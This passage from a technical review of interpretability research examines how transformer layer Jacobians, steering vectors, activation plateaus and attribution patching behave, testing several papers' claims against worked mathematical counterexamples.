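where S is the root-mean-square size of the state's coordinates and P removes the part of a deviation that points along the state. If the state doubles in size, the next part of the layer becomes half as sensitive to a change of fixed size. Aubry and colleagues found that the state's length grows roughly exponentially with depth in most of the language models they studied. Together, these results would make R smaller in later layers even if all layers had similar weights. This is an inference from separate measurements, and it still needs a direct test.

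The OLMo control shows that before training, R is small and the eigenvalues of J cluster around 1, so nearly all layers are close to symmetric. Training lowers self-alignment most in the early and middle layers, so the near-symmetry of OLMo's late layers is mostly left over from initialisation.

### Complex eigenvalues and rotation

As noted earlier, Fernando and Guitchounts interpret their 98% of complex eigenvalues as rotation, but random matrices have a similar percentage. Edelman, Kostlan and Shub proved that an n × n matrix of independent Gaussian numbers has on average about

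√(2n/π)

real eigenvalues when n is large. That gives 51 for the 4,096 dimensions of Llama and OLMo, and 40 for Gemma's 2,560, so even a random matrix of Gemma's size would have 98.4% of its eigenvalues in complex pairs. Adding the identity doesn't change which eigenvalues are real, so the comparison applies to J as well as R.

The number of real eigenvalues varies little from one random matrix to the next. *Complex Random Matrices have no Real Eigenvalues* (2016) gives the variance, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 5.5 for n = 4,096. It also gives the probability that every eigenvalue is real, 2 to the power −n(n − 1)/4. This is 71% for a 2 × 2 matrix but only about 1 in 6 million for a 10 × 10 matrix, so one should expect complex pairs in a large matrix without special structure. *The Number of Real Eigenvalues of a Random Sign Matrix* (2026) extends the count from Gaussian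 matrices to matrices whose entries are all randomly +1 or −1.

If the 98% figure for complex eigenvalues is accurate, about 82 of Llama's 4,096 eigenvalues are real in a typical layer, which is more than in a random matrix of the same size. The count is therefore not evidence that training added rotation.

Fernando and Guitchounts also use "rotation" in another sense, calling Llama's early layers "near-pure rotators" because of their low self-alignment. But a true rotation preserves every length, so its singular values are all 1 and it is a normal matrix. These layers stretch some directions about a million times more than others and are strongly non-normal.

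Low self-alignment means that the input directions a layer stretches most differ from the output directions it maps them to. This can happen even when all the eigenvalues are real. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 100) and (0.01, 0) maps the second axis to the first with a gain of 100, so its strongest input and output directions are orthogonal, yet its eigenvalues are 1 and −1.

The measure can also miss actual rotations. For example, a matrix can rotate one plane by 90° while doubling lengths, and rotate a second, perpendicular plane by 90° without stretching it. All four eigenvalues are complex, but each plane maps to itself, so the overlap between the two strongest input directions and the two strongest output directions is 1. The phrase "rotation-dominated early layers" is best read as "strongly non-normal early layers".

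### Whether layers share directions

Aubry and colleagues compared singular directions across layers in more than 30 language models. They took the strongest input and output directions of one layer's R and expressed another layer's R in terms of them. If the two layers share these directions, the result is a diagonal matrix of the second layer's singular values. Trained models produced clear diagonals, both between layers and between tokens in the same layer, while untrained models did not. In Pythia 6.9B and 12B, whose developers saved versions throughout training, this coupling strengthened during training and became strongest between neighbouring layers.

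Fernando and Guitchounts seem to have found the opposite. In Llama, the overlap between one layer's strongest output directions and the next layer's strongest input directions averaged 0.016, the same as for random directions. With the identity removed, the average overlap was 0.019 in Llama and 0.060 in trained OLMo, where it reached 0.09 to 0.15 in layers 6 to 14.

The two measures can disagree without either being wrong. Aubry and colleagues compare input directions across layers, and output directions across layers. Suppose every layer has the same R, with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), so each layer adds the second coordinate to the first. The layers are perfectly coupled by this measure, but what each layer adds lies along the first axis, and the next layer's R responds only to the second. After 32 layers, a unit change in the second coordinate has added 32 to the first, so the growth is linear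 rather than exponential.

Aubry and colleagues explain the growth of the state by showing that if all layers have the same R, and its input and output directions match, the state's component along a direction with singular value s grows by a factor of 1 + s per layer. With s = 0.1, the component becomes 21 times larger over 32 layers. But the low self-alignment of R in Llama suggests that its strongest input and output directions mostly differ.

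The explanation also applies the Jacobian to the state itself, although a Jacobian describes how deviations from a state change. Lengthening the state without changing its direction leaves the normalised input to attention unchanged, so attention's derivative along the state is zero, but attention still adds a nonzero vector to the state. The state's growth therefore depends partly on the constant term of the expansion, which the explanation omits.

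The most striking result in Aubry and colleagues' paper is a correlation between average coupling and scores on a public set of benchmarks, with an R² of 0.8. Coupling predicted scores better than the number of parameters, depth or width did. The coupling score is

1 − (size of the mismatch)/(sum of the top K singular values).

This score's baseline, its value when two layers share no directions, depends on K and on how evenly the top K singular values are spread. If they are all equal, the baseline is 1 − 1/√K, which is 0.68 for K = 10 and 0.95 for K = 400. If one singular value dominates, the baseline is close to 0. Two models with equally well-aligned layers can therefore score differently if one model's singular values are more evenly spread. The benchmark comparison set K to a tenth of the model's width, about 400 for many of the models. The diagonal patterns are better evidence than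 this score that layers share directions.

Even a perfect measure of coupling would not show why coupling correlates with accuracy. Both rise during training, so better-trained models would tend to have more of both, whether or not one causes the other. The same applies to Aubry and colleagues' small image classifiers, where R² reached 0.93 across saved versions from three training runs.

### Which parts of a layer amplify changes

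Jaca and colleagues measured the parts of each layer separately to find out where amplification comes from, using real text with its context. The MLP's largest singular value was above 1 in every layer. On average, the MLP also increased the squared length of a randomly chosen deviation, except in the first few layers. Attention's largest singular value over the whole sequence was above 1 in every layer and grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens. A second model, Phi-4-mini, gave similar results. Jaca and colleagues conclude that attention and the MLP stretch deviations while normalisation limits them.

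However, they differentiated the MLP with respect to its normalised input. If the residual stream has a root-mean-square size of 10, normalisation shrinks a deviation at least tenfold, so an MLP that then stretches it by a factor of 5 adds at most half the original deviation. The MLP Jacobian's largest singular value can therefore be well above 1 while R's is below 1. As with any non-normal system, strong stretching at each step doesn't guarantee growth over many steps.

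Their test on complete layers is more informative. They pushed a single token's state by a small amount and followed the deviation through the network. It grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed roughly constant through the middle ones and shrank in the last few. In the middle layers, the deviation's length was proportional to the size of the initial push raised to the power 0.993 ± 0.007. A linear system would give an exponent of exactly 1. This is good evidence that a linear approximation predicts how the size of the deviation scales for small pushes, but it does not test the predicted direction. For the smallest pushes, rounding errors in 16-bit arithmetic put a lower limit on the size of the deviation.

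Jaca and colleagues compare this pattern to the one Fernando and Guitchounts found, but the two match only loosely. In Llama, the share of eigenvalues with magnitude above 1 is lowest in the middle layers, at 17% to 30%. The eigenvalues spread out again in the late layers, which does not suggest a contraction at the end.

Jaca and colleagues also argue that language models are chaotic. They changed a prompt's embeddings, the vectors that represent its tokens at the input, by a tiny amount and let the model generate text, always choosing the most likely next token. In about 90% of cases, the original and altered runs produced identical tokens at first, then differed in one token and separated abruptly. Before that point, the distance between their hidden states sometimes shrank. Exponential curves generally fitted the separation poorly, and Jaca and colleagues acknowledge that the discrete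 choice of tokens prevents a robust estimate of the largest Lyapunov exponent. The model is clearly sensitive to small changes, but much of this sensitivity may come from close choices between tokens, where a tiny change can alter which token is chosen even if the system is not chaotic.

To study amplification, Fernando and Guitchounts asked which coordinates of the residual stream have the largest effect on a layer's output. They grouped coordinates whose activity was correlated across texts and identified "boundary" coordinates, which were linked to several groups. In untrained OLMo, layers responded no more strongly to boundary coordinates than to others. After 471,000 training steps, the response to boundary coordinates was significantly stronger in 14 of 32 layers, and by the end of pretraining it was significantly stronger in 24. In Llama, it was significantly stronger in 16 of 32 layers.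 In Gemma, it was significantly stronger in 4 of 42 layers and significantly weaker in 13.

These effects are modest, with a median difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation in trained OLMo, and they depend on how one groups the coordinates. Across four grouping methods, the number of layers with a significant effect ranged from 4 to 24 in trained OLMo and from 1 to 16 in Llama. No layer in untrained OLMo showed a significant effect with any method, so training seems to produce some relationship, but its extent is uncertain.

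### Matrices that reproduce a layer's output

Multiplying a layer's Jacobian by the state doesn't generally give the layer's output, because the linearisation also has a constant term. In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) constructed a matrix that does give the output, which he calls the detached Jacobian. His method runs the model on a text and records the attention weights, the amount by which each normalisation divides the state, and the gate values that control the units in each MLP. It then treats these as constants when differentiating. With no constant offsets in the model's layers, the remaining computation is exactly linear.

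The activation function Swish is a simple example of the difference between freezing a gate and taking the true derivative. Swish multiplies its input x by a gate between 0 and 1, sigmoid(x). At x = 2 the gate is 0.881, so freezing it gives the linear function 0.881x, whose slope is 0.881. The true derivative is 1.091, which is larger because increasing x also increases the gate.

| | At x = 2 | At x = 2.1 |
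|---|---|---|
| True output | 1.762 | 1.871 |
| Frozen gate: 0.881x | 1.762 | 1.850 |
| Tangent: 1.762 + 1.091(x − 2) | 1.762 | 1.871 |

The frozen rule reproduces the output at an input of 2 without a constant term, but it underestimates the effect of a change in the input by about a fifth. The detached Jacobian therefore shows how the model assembled its output from a particular input, but predicting the response to a perturbation requires the true Jacobian. Golden warns that the detached Jacobian can be very different for a nearby input. The title of his revised paper, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025), is more accurate.

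For a whole model, the method gives one matrix per input token. Multiplying each matrix by its token's embedding and adding the results reproduces the model's output vector with a relative error of about one part in a million at 32-bit precision. Golden showed this for several model families, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, with up to 70 billion parameters.

Such a matrix can reproduce an output exactly without explaining it, because infinitely many matrices send one vector to another. For an input x and an output y, the matrix yxᵀ/‖x‖² maps x to y exactly but reveals nothing about the network. Golden's matrices are more interesting because they contain the model's own weights, and their strongest directions often correspond to recognisable words. Given "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.1 8B continued with "Golden". The leading output directions in its later layers corresponded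 to words such as "bridge", "toll" and "Golden", while those in its early layers were unintelligible. This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from only a few prompts.

Another way to get a matrix is to fit one to data. *CAST* (Fu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) did this for each layer of four models, including GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. It collected the states entering and leaving the layer for 2,000 Wikipedia sequences and found the linear map that best predicted the outgoing states from the incoming ones. A fitted map describes how states differ across a dataset, which may differ greatly from how the layer responds to a small change. For example, if a unit follows h′ = tanh(1.5h) and the data contain only the states −1 and 1, the best-fitting line has a slope of 0.905, but the Jacobian at either state is 0.271.

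The fit worsened with depth. In GPT-2, the unexplained part of the output was about 11% of the output's length in the first layer and 38% in the last. Because 38% of the length is only about 15% of the squared length, the fitted maps capture much of the variation between states even where they fit worst, but their singular values cannot be used in place of those of the true Jacobians.

### How many directions survive all the layers

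The strongest claim to come from these measurements is that trained transformers narrow a perturbation to a few directions. Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied the Jacobians from a given layer to the last one and calculated the effective rank of the product,

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ = σᵢ²/Σ σⱼ².

A Jacobian with n equal singular values and the rest zero has an effective rank of n. The effective rank was about 436 for Llama's last layer alone, but 6.7 for all 32 layers together. It was 5.9 for Gemma's 42 layers together. For OLMo's whole stack, it fell from about 326 before training to about 42 afterwards.

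To save computation, the Llama calculations kept only the 512 largest singular values. The figure of 436 is therefore close to the maximum possible, and the true value may be much larger. The same cap applies to OLMo's 326. Relative to the untrained stack, which is the fairer comparison, OLMo's effective rank falls about eightfold, or more if the cap lowered the untrained value. Fernando and Guitchounts describe the fall as two orders of magnitude because they compare the trained stack with a single untrained layer, whose effective rank is about 4,006.

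The effective rank can be low even when no deviation shrinks. Suppose that the 32 layers together enlarge seven directions a thousandfold and preserve the remaining 4,089 exactly. The effective rank is then 7.1. Fernando and Guitchounts write that only about seven of Llama's 4,096 input directions "survive end-to-end", but their measurement shows only that about seven directions account for most of the squared gain. A low effective rank also doesn't limit how many features the model can use, because the strongest directions can change from one text to another.

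Fernando and Guitchounts cite Golden and Fu and colleagues as independent evidence of the same narrowing. The matrices differ in important ways.

| Source | Matrix | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Fernando and Guitchounts | derivative of a layer for a token without context | response to a small change |
| Aubry and colleagues | derivative of what a layer adds, with context | response to a small change |
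| Jaca and colleagues | derivative of each part of a layer, with context | response to a small change |
| Golden | layers with gates, attention and normalisation frozen | how one output was assembled |
| Fu and colleagues | best linear fit across a dataset | how states vary together |

Golden's results agree best with those of Fernando and Guitchounts. He measures stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, and finds that it falls steadily as more layers are included. Fernando and Guitchounts put his final values for Llama 3.2 3B at about 1 to 3. Stable rank is never higher than effective rank for the same matrix, so values below 7 are unsurprising. Fernando and Guitchounts' method shows that a few directions dominate the network's response to small changes, and Golden's shows that a few directions dominate the construction of its output.

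Fu and colleagues' results are less similar. They estimated the rank of each layer separately by counting the singular values above a threshold. In GPT-2, which has 768 coordinates, the count fell from 728 to 323 between layers 2 and 3 and then rose to 756 by the last layer, so it dipped in the middle rather than narrowing progressively. When they repeated the analysis with a nonlinear transformation of the states, the rank stayed high throughout.

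To find the cause of the narrowing, Fernando and Guitchounts used the Schur form to separate the eigenvalues of each layer's Jacobian from its non-normal part. They then removed or doubled the non-normal part, kept the eigenvalues fixed, and multiplied the Jacobians again.

| Model | Effective rank, non-normal part removed | Unchanged | Doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 45.4 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| OLMo, trained | 314 | 55.5 | 12.4 |
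| Gemma | 39.3 | 5.9 | 1.6 |

The baseline values for Llama and OLMo differ slightly from the earlier ones. In untrained OLMo, the same changes made little difference. Non-normality therefore contributes substantially to the narrowing in all three trained models. Fernando and Guitchounts say that removing it "largely dissolves" the bottleneck. This is a fair description of OLMo, where the result is close to the untrained value. In Llama, much of the narrowing remains, since an effective rank of 45 is only about a tenth of the value for the last layer alone.

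Two controls help to explain the narrowing. Replacing the non-normal part with random numbers of the same total size raised the effective rank to 216 in Llama and 349 in OLMo, so the size of that part alone cannot explain it. Keeping each layer's eigenvalues and non-normal part but giving the layer a random set of axes raised the effective rank to only 16.5 in Llama but to 305 in OLMo. In OLMo, the narrowing seems to depend on how the directions of successive layers fit together, whereas in Llama the internal structure of each layer produces most of it. This is consistent with the overlap between neighbouring layers, which was above chance in OLMo's middle layers and close to chance in Llama.

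The Schur form is not unique. It depends on the order in which the eigenvalues are listed, so the figure of 45.4 could change with the ordering. For example, removing the non-normal part of the matrix with rows (0.9, 5) and (0, 0.8) leaves a matrix that scales the first axis by 0.9 and the second by 0.8. Listing the eigenvalues in the other order almost exactly swaps the two factors. Repeating the test with several orderings would show how much the figure changes. The test also uses only mean Jacobians and does not run the altered layers in a model, so it does not show whether the narrowing affects the model's predictions.

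## Pushing language model activations to test linear predictions

A Jacobian predicts how a network will respond to a change in its state, and the direct way to test the prediction is to make the change. Researchers add a vector to the residual stream at one layer and token, run the remaining layers, and compare the result with an ordinary run. Let h be the original state, and let G be the function that takes it to whatever they measure later, such as a deeper layer's state or the score of a possible next token. If A is the derivative of G at h, linearisation predicts that a push of size s in direction δ changes the measurement by

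G(h + sδ) − G(h) ≈ sAδ.

Under a linear approximation, doubling the push should double the response, and reversing the push should reverse the response. Pushing along δ₁ and δ₂ together should produce the sum of their separate responses. These predictions fail when the second-order terms become large. For example, if the output is the product xy and both coordinates start at zero, changing either one alone does nothing, but changing both by s changes the output by s², which is 0.01 for s = 0.1 and 1 for s = 1.

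*Transformer Field Theory* (2026) tests both predictions on a logit difference, the gap between a model's scores for two possible next tokens, by injecting pushes of various sizes at chosen layers and tokens. The gradient predicts the response well when the pushes are small. Any differentiable network would pass this test for small enough pushes, so the test is useful for finding how small they have to be. Jaca and colleagues found near-exact proportionality, which shows that the range of push sizes that work can be wide enough to measure through a whole model.

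Linearisation predicts that the squared length of the response to a push sδ is proportional to s², but the actual squared length also contains a term in s³. *How Local Is Local Enough?* (2026), which studies image encoders, pairs each push with its opposite and averages the two results, which cancels the s³ term because its sign changes with the push. Without this step, the linear range can appear to end earlier than it does.

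### Layers that oppose the layer before

Patrawala and colleagues tested how one layer responds to what the previous layer added. They first measured the cosine similarity between the contributions of every pair of layers, averaged over about 100,000 tokens. A cosine of 1 means two contributions point the same way, 0 that they are perpendicular and −1 that they are opposite. In five of the seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the contributions of adjacent layers pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.2 and values as low as −0.4. Contributions from layers further apart were mostly perpendicular or pointed partly the same way. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show this pattern.

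A cosine of −0.2 is well outside what chance would produce. Random directions in Llama's 4,096 dimensions have cosines with a standard deviation of about 0.016. Layers use only part of that space, so a fairer baseline compares adjacent layers' contributions on different tokens. Those cosines average about −0.004 with a standard deviation of 0.033, which still puts −0.2 six standard deviations away. But if two contributions have equal length and a cosine of −0.2, the second cancels only a fifth of the first. The cancelling component makes up 4% of the second contribution's squared length, and the rest is orthogonal to the first contribution.

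The opposition is learned during pretraining. In OLMo 7B, it was absent 5% of the way through and had begun to appear by 21%. It was also more frequent on some tokens than others. Patrawala and colleagues counted a correction whenever the cosine between adjacent layers fell below −0.1. In Llama 3.1 8B, the token "202" averaged 16.7 corrections across the layers, while "sustainability" averaged 7.6. Numbers, dates and punctuation were among the tokens with the most corrections, and each additional 1,000 tokens of context came with about one more correction per token. The researchers suggest that the mechanism helps with tokens whose meaning depends on earlier text.

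Patrawala and colleagues tested whether the second layer responds directly to the first, because two layers could also oppose each other if both were responding to the same earlier state. They added αa to the second layer's input, where a is the first layer's contribution and α runs from −1, which removes that contribution, to 1, which doubles it. They measured the cosine between a and what the second layer added. As α rose, the second layer opposed the first layer's contribution more strongly, and the relationship was close to a straight line. This is good evidence that the second layer responds to the first.

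The cosine with a is less direct evidence of linearity. If b is what the second layer normally adds, the linear prediction for its new output is b + αRa, where R is the residual Jacobian. The component of this output along a is exactly linear in α, but the cosine also depends on the output's total length. Suppose a and b have length 1, their cosine is −0.2, and Ra = −0.3a. As α goes from −1 to 0 to 1, the component along a goes from 0.1 to −0.2 to −0.5, while the cosine goes from 0.10 to −0.20 to −0.45. Linearisation predicts a nearly straight line here, but a small departure from linearity would be hard to see.

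The same example explains why the second layer sometimes added a vector pointing along the first layer's contribution when Patrawala and colleagues removed that contribution entirely. They connect this to self-repair, in which later parts of a model compensate for damage to earlier ones, but caution that it may be unrelated to ordinary correction. A linear response is enough to produce the effect. In the example, the cosine becomes positive at α = −1 because the response to a is stronger than the original opposition.

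A separate check in the appendix tests the Jacobian itself by dividing the length of the prediction error by the length of the true change in the layer's output. Across 46 Jacobians, this relative error was about 5% for pushes of up to about a tenth of the previous layer's contribution. The correction started to weaken for pushes of more than about twice the contribution. The linear description of a single layer is therefore accurate for small changes in what the previous layer wrote. All the pushes were along a, so the check did not measure the Jacobian's accuracy in other directions.

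### Corrected, reinforced and untouched directions

A layer could oppose the previous contribution by shrinking all of it or by removing only some parts. To find out which, Patrawala and colleagues sorted the eigenvectors of the symmetric part of R by eigenvalue into corrected (negative), reinforced (positive) and untouched (near zero) directions. For each pair of layers, they examined the eigenvalues of the fifty eigenvectors that carried most of a. They did this for 50 cases with correction and 50 without.

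| Layer pairs | Peaks in the eigenvalues | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| With correction | about −1 and about 0.5 | some directions cancelled, others strengthened |
| Without correction | about 0 | little interaction with the previous layer |

Uniform shrinking would have produced a single negative peak, so the two peaks are good evidence that correction is selective. They selected the cases by the layer's total output, while the eigenvalues describe how that output responds to a change, so the selection does not guarantee this result. But the fifty directions together account for only a little over 15% of a's squared length. The rest is spread over thousands of other directions, and about three quarters of all the eigenvalues are negative.

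The peak at −1 does not establish the complete reversal that Patrawala and colleagues infer from it, because the symmetric part leaves out anything a layer adds at right angles to a push. For example, if R has rows (−1, −2) and (2, −1), its symmetric part has two eigenvalues of −1, so both directions count as fully corrected. But a push of (1, 0) makes the layer add (−1, 2), and the deviation leaving the layer is (0, 2). The layer has removed the deviation from its original direction and written it, at twice the size, in another, so the information is still there.

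Patrawala and colleagues explain the pattern with a hypothesis called propose-and-reject, in which one layer writes several candidate features and the next, which has gathered more context through attention, removes the wrong ones. At the end of the number 1,808,202, for example, a layer might propose "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might keep only "million". They say that they did not test this explicitly. Their results are consistent with it, but also with a layer reading a feature and rewriting it in a form that later layers can use, as in the example above. Measuring the full output J for corrected directions, not only the part along the push, would help distinguish deletion from rewriting. Showing that the deleted features are wrong candidates would also require knowing what those features mean.

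Correction of excess length cannot fully explain the opposition between layers. Normalisation removes the residual stream's length from the inputs to attention and the MLP, so one layer might add too much and the next might remove the excess. But this would reduce the whole contribution, whereas the observed opposition acts on selected directions. The opposition also persists in Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, which place their normalisation differently.

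### One direction with four effects

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector to its activations, usually a much larger push than the ones that test a derivative. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) shows how badly both linear predictions can fail at that scale. Hewitt used gradient descent to find a single direction in which four sizes of push each steer the model towards a different task, and not towards the other three. One of the tasks is writing with negative sentiment. He also trained two vectors that each steer for their own task but, when added together, steer for a third, unrelated one.

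Hewitt tests the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that high-level concepts correspond to directions in a model's activations. He quotes a version from the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, in which a longer vector represents a more intense feature and adding vectors combines their features. The first experiment contradicts the claim about length, and the second contradicts the claim about addition. Hewitt concludes that researchers should not rely on either claim, particularly in safety work, and should judge interventions by strong evaluations of their effects.

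One objection is that these vectors are unnatural, because Hewitt optimised them to behave strangely. Other methods derive a steering vector from the model's ordinary activity, for example by subtracting its average activation on one kind of text from its average on another. Hewitt sees no reason to call those vectors more natural. He argues that averages of high-dimensional activations are odd too, and that vectors trained by gradient descent steer better while preserving the quality of the text. He invites anyone who thinks the distinction matters to define it precisely and show that the definition excludes his examples.

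This reply is convincing against the claim that every direction has one meaning at every size. It is less convincing against a narrower claim about the directions a model uses when processing ordinary text, because the experiments show that strange directions exist but not that they are common. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be linear and that a direction may behave linearly in some contexts, but he objects to treating linearity as something to rely on.

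Both experiments are consistent with a correct derivative, because a derivative describes the response to a push only as its size approaches zero. A function can have a well-defined derivative and still reverse its behaviour under larger pushes. For example, if an output changes as sin(s) when the push has size s, the linear prediction at s = 0.1 is 0.1 and the true change is 0.0998. At s = 4, the prediction is 4 and the true change is −0.757. The four effects of Hewitt's direction could arise in the same way, as larger pushes move the activations through regions where the model behaves differently. His result does rule out using the response at one size to predict the response at a much larger one without checking.

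Linear predictions are more accurate for pushes near the end of a model, where fewer nonlinear layers remain. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) treats the final readout as approximately linear, so a steering vector's effect on the next token can be estimated by passing the vector directly through the output weights. It scores 24 concept pairs by how easily this readout can recover the concept from the state. Pairs with higher scores showed stronger steering. The vectors had an effect only in late layers, such as layer 22 of Gemma and layer 13 of OLMo, even though earlier layers already contained the concepts in a nonlinear form.

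### Flat regions around real activations

How far a linear prediction stays accurate also depends on where the push starts. Researchers have found that the states a language model produces from real text tend to sit in plateaus, regions where moderate pushes have little effect on the output. At the edge of a plateau, a small additional push can change the output a lot. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found that these regions are absent in untrained models, and that their boundaries become sharper with more training and in larger models.

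In *Activation plateaus where and how they emerge*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) looked for the cause of activation plateaus in GPT-2 Large. They took two texts that differed only in the last token, gradually moved that token's state from its value in one text to its value in the other, and recorded how the states in later layers changed. For some pairs of texts, the later states hardly changed, then jumped, then hardly changed again. The jump became sharper with every layer between the state they moved and the state they measured. For other pairs, the later states changed steadily, so not every pair of states has plateaus between them.

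Holding the MLP outputs constant during the interpolation removed the plateaus, while holding the attention outputs constant made little difference. A version of the model without normalisation layers gave almost the same curves. Shinkle and Heimersheim also computed the MLPs' Jacobians along the path, whose overall size peaked at the boundary. Measuring the Jacobian at many points therefore gives information about a plateau. A Jacobian measured at a single point in the flat part correctly predicts a small response to a small push, but does not reveal the boundary.

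Repeatedly applying the single unit h′ = tanh(1.5h) sharpens the boundary at 0. Over ten steps, its slope of 1.5 at 0 becomes about 58, and its slope of 0.394 at the stable state 0.859 becomes about 0.00009. Every state that starts between 0.2 and 1 ends within 0.002 of 0.859, while states just on either side of 0 end up far apart. This is only an analogy, because a transformer's layers all differ, but it shows that a stack of layers can behave almost like a switch even if no single layer is very nonlinear.

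Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, mapped these regions in four models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. They moved a state vector around a circle, keeping the vector's length constant, passed every point through several layers, and measured how fast the output moved. This speed is the length of the vector produced by multiplying the Jacobian by the direction of travel. Real states lay where the speed was low, and a barrier of high speed separated one real state from another. Artificial states with the same mean and covariance also lay in low-speed regions, but had no barrier between them. Barrier height distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with scores of 0.938 to 0.996, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

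Finlayson and colleagues call the low-speed regions attracting basins. Low speed alone doesn't establish attraction, because it means only that the layers stretch differences less there than elsewhere on the circle. Better evidence comes from following artificial states through further layers, where their lengths gradually began to grow at the same rate as those of real states. This suggests that the model moves them towards more typical positions.

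If steering works by moving a state from one region to another, the right push size should vary from token to token. Finlayson and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 8B with a vector that turns English output into Chinese. Their adaptive method measures the speed along the steering direction and stops the push where that speed is lowest in the neighbouring region. The table shows the share of tokens for which the model's top prediction was Chinese.

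| Size of the push | Wikipedia text | Other web text |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, not tuned | 59.2% | 58.6% |
| Fixed, tuned on examples | 68.1% | 74.8% |
| Adaptive | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| Best size for each token | 79.1% | 82.4% |

Without any tuning, the adaptive method beat the tuned fixed size, and by a wider margin on unfamiliar text, so the map of regions contains information about the model's behaviour. But the improvement was only one to three percentage points, and most of the gain over the untuned push came from choosing a better fixed size. On Wikipedia text, pushing each token by its best size still did ten percentage points better than the adaptive method, so the low point of the next region is often not the best place to stop.

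### Mixtures of two pushes

Flat regions also make it possible to test whether the model responds differently to directions that carry a concept. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated states near the start of six models towards a chosen direction and recorded the angle at which the change near the end of the model crossed a threshold. They then repeated this with mixtures of two directions. They describe the results with an exponent p in

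(x/x₀)ᵖ + (y/y₀)ᵖ = 1,

where x and y are the amounts of the two pushes needed in a mixture, and x₀ and y₀ are the amounts needed separately. With p = 2, the boundary is an ellipse and mixtures have no disadvantage. With a larger p, a mixture needs a larger push than either direction alone.

Directions for concepts such as gender, wealth and language had a median exponent of 2.30 in Gemma 2 9B, compared with about 2 for three kinds of control direction. The concept directions stayed above 2 in all six models. The difference is small, since at p = 2.3 an even mixture has to be only about 5% larger than a single push to have the same effect. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the model suppresses mixtures as noise and stays responsive to single features, which it would need to do if it computes with more features than it has dimensions. They add that the flatness may reflect some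 other kind of learned robustness, and that a high exponent is not enough to identify a feature.

A linear response can also produce an exponent above 2. The length of a linear response to two pushes depends on the angle between the separate responses, and the boundary is an untilted ellipse only if they are perpendicular. If the angle is slightly more than 90 degrees, the responses partly cancel and a mixture needs a larger push. A cosine of about −0.09 between them is enough to make an even mixture look like p = 2.3. The controls make a general bias unlikely, but they do not rule out this explanation for concept directions in particular. Reversing one of the two directions is a simple way to check. The exponent would fall below 2 if the response is linear, but stay above 2 if the network really responds more strongly to single features than to mixtures.

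### Errors in attribution patching

Attribution patching is the most widely used linear prediction in this field, and researchers have measured its errors in detail. It approximates activation patching, which tests whether a component matters by replacing its activation on one prompt with its activation on a slightly different prompt, then measuring the change in a score M. This takes a separate run of the model for every component. Attribution patching instead computes the gradient of M once and estimates the effect of changing a component's activation by δ as

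∇M · δ.

This is the first-order prediction for a particular push, and its error is ½δᵀHδ plus higher-order terms, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of M. Such pushes are useful tests because they are differences between states the model actually produces, and the experimenter cannot shrink them to suit the approximation. When a deviation of −1 from 0.859 carried the tanh unit across zero, its output changed 2.7 times as much as the slope predicted. Similarly, a gradient measured in a flat region will underestimate the effect of any patch that crosses the region's boundary.

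Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared the estimates with exact measurements for fourteen combinations of model and task. In each, the average error on the five components with the largest true effects was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. The table also includes their correction, which adds the second-order term either once or in five smaller steps along the path.

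| Model and task | First order | Second order, one step | Second order, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, choosing between names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, choosing between names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia 410M, choosing between names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, recalling facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B, recalling facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

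Curvature explains most of the error in the first two rows, and accounting for it makes those estimates accurate. In Pythia, the patch is so large that a single second-order step overshoots and more than doubles the error. Adding a term to a Taylor expansion can therefore make it less accurate when the push is outside the range where the expansion is useful.

The fact-recall results are harder to explain. Smaller steps should bring the estimate closer to the exact effect, because adding up the gradient along the whole path gives the total change in M. Yet going from one step to five barely helped. In Gemma 2 2B, where Zhang and Wang could also average the gradient at ten points along the path, the two methods left almost identical errors of 40.7% and 40.6%. Smooth curvature cannot easily explain an error that neither method reduces. The score may change abruptly between the sampled points,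 or the estimate and the measurement may differ in some other way.

Correcting for the nonlinearity of the patched component alone does not work. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting with the component's curvature produced errors of over 750%. The important nonlinearity is in the later layers. This fits the finding that plateaus sharpen with each additional layer.

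Dividing the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order estimate can flag unreliable estimates without the exact test. A ratio near 1 means curvature could cancel the estimate or double it. In Pythia, flagging ratios above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off. One attention head in GPT-2 was the seventh most important by exact measurement but ranked only 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Its ratio was 1.32, and the second-order correction moved it up to 12th.

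Linear estimates often rank components more accurately than they predict individual effects. In the same GPT-2 task, attribution patching found 95% of the twenty most important heads. Researchers can therefore reasonably use linear estimates to choose candidates and then patch those candidates exactly. However, this may miss components whose effects the linear estimates understate, because exact patching tests only the chosen candidates.

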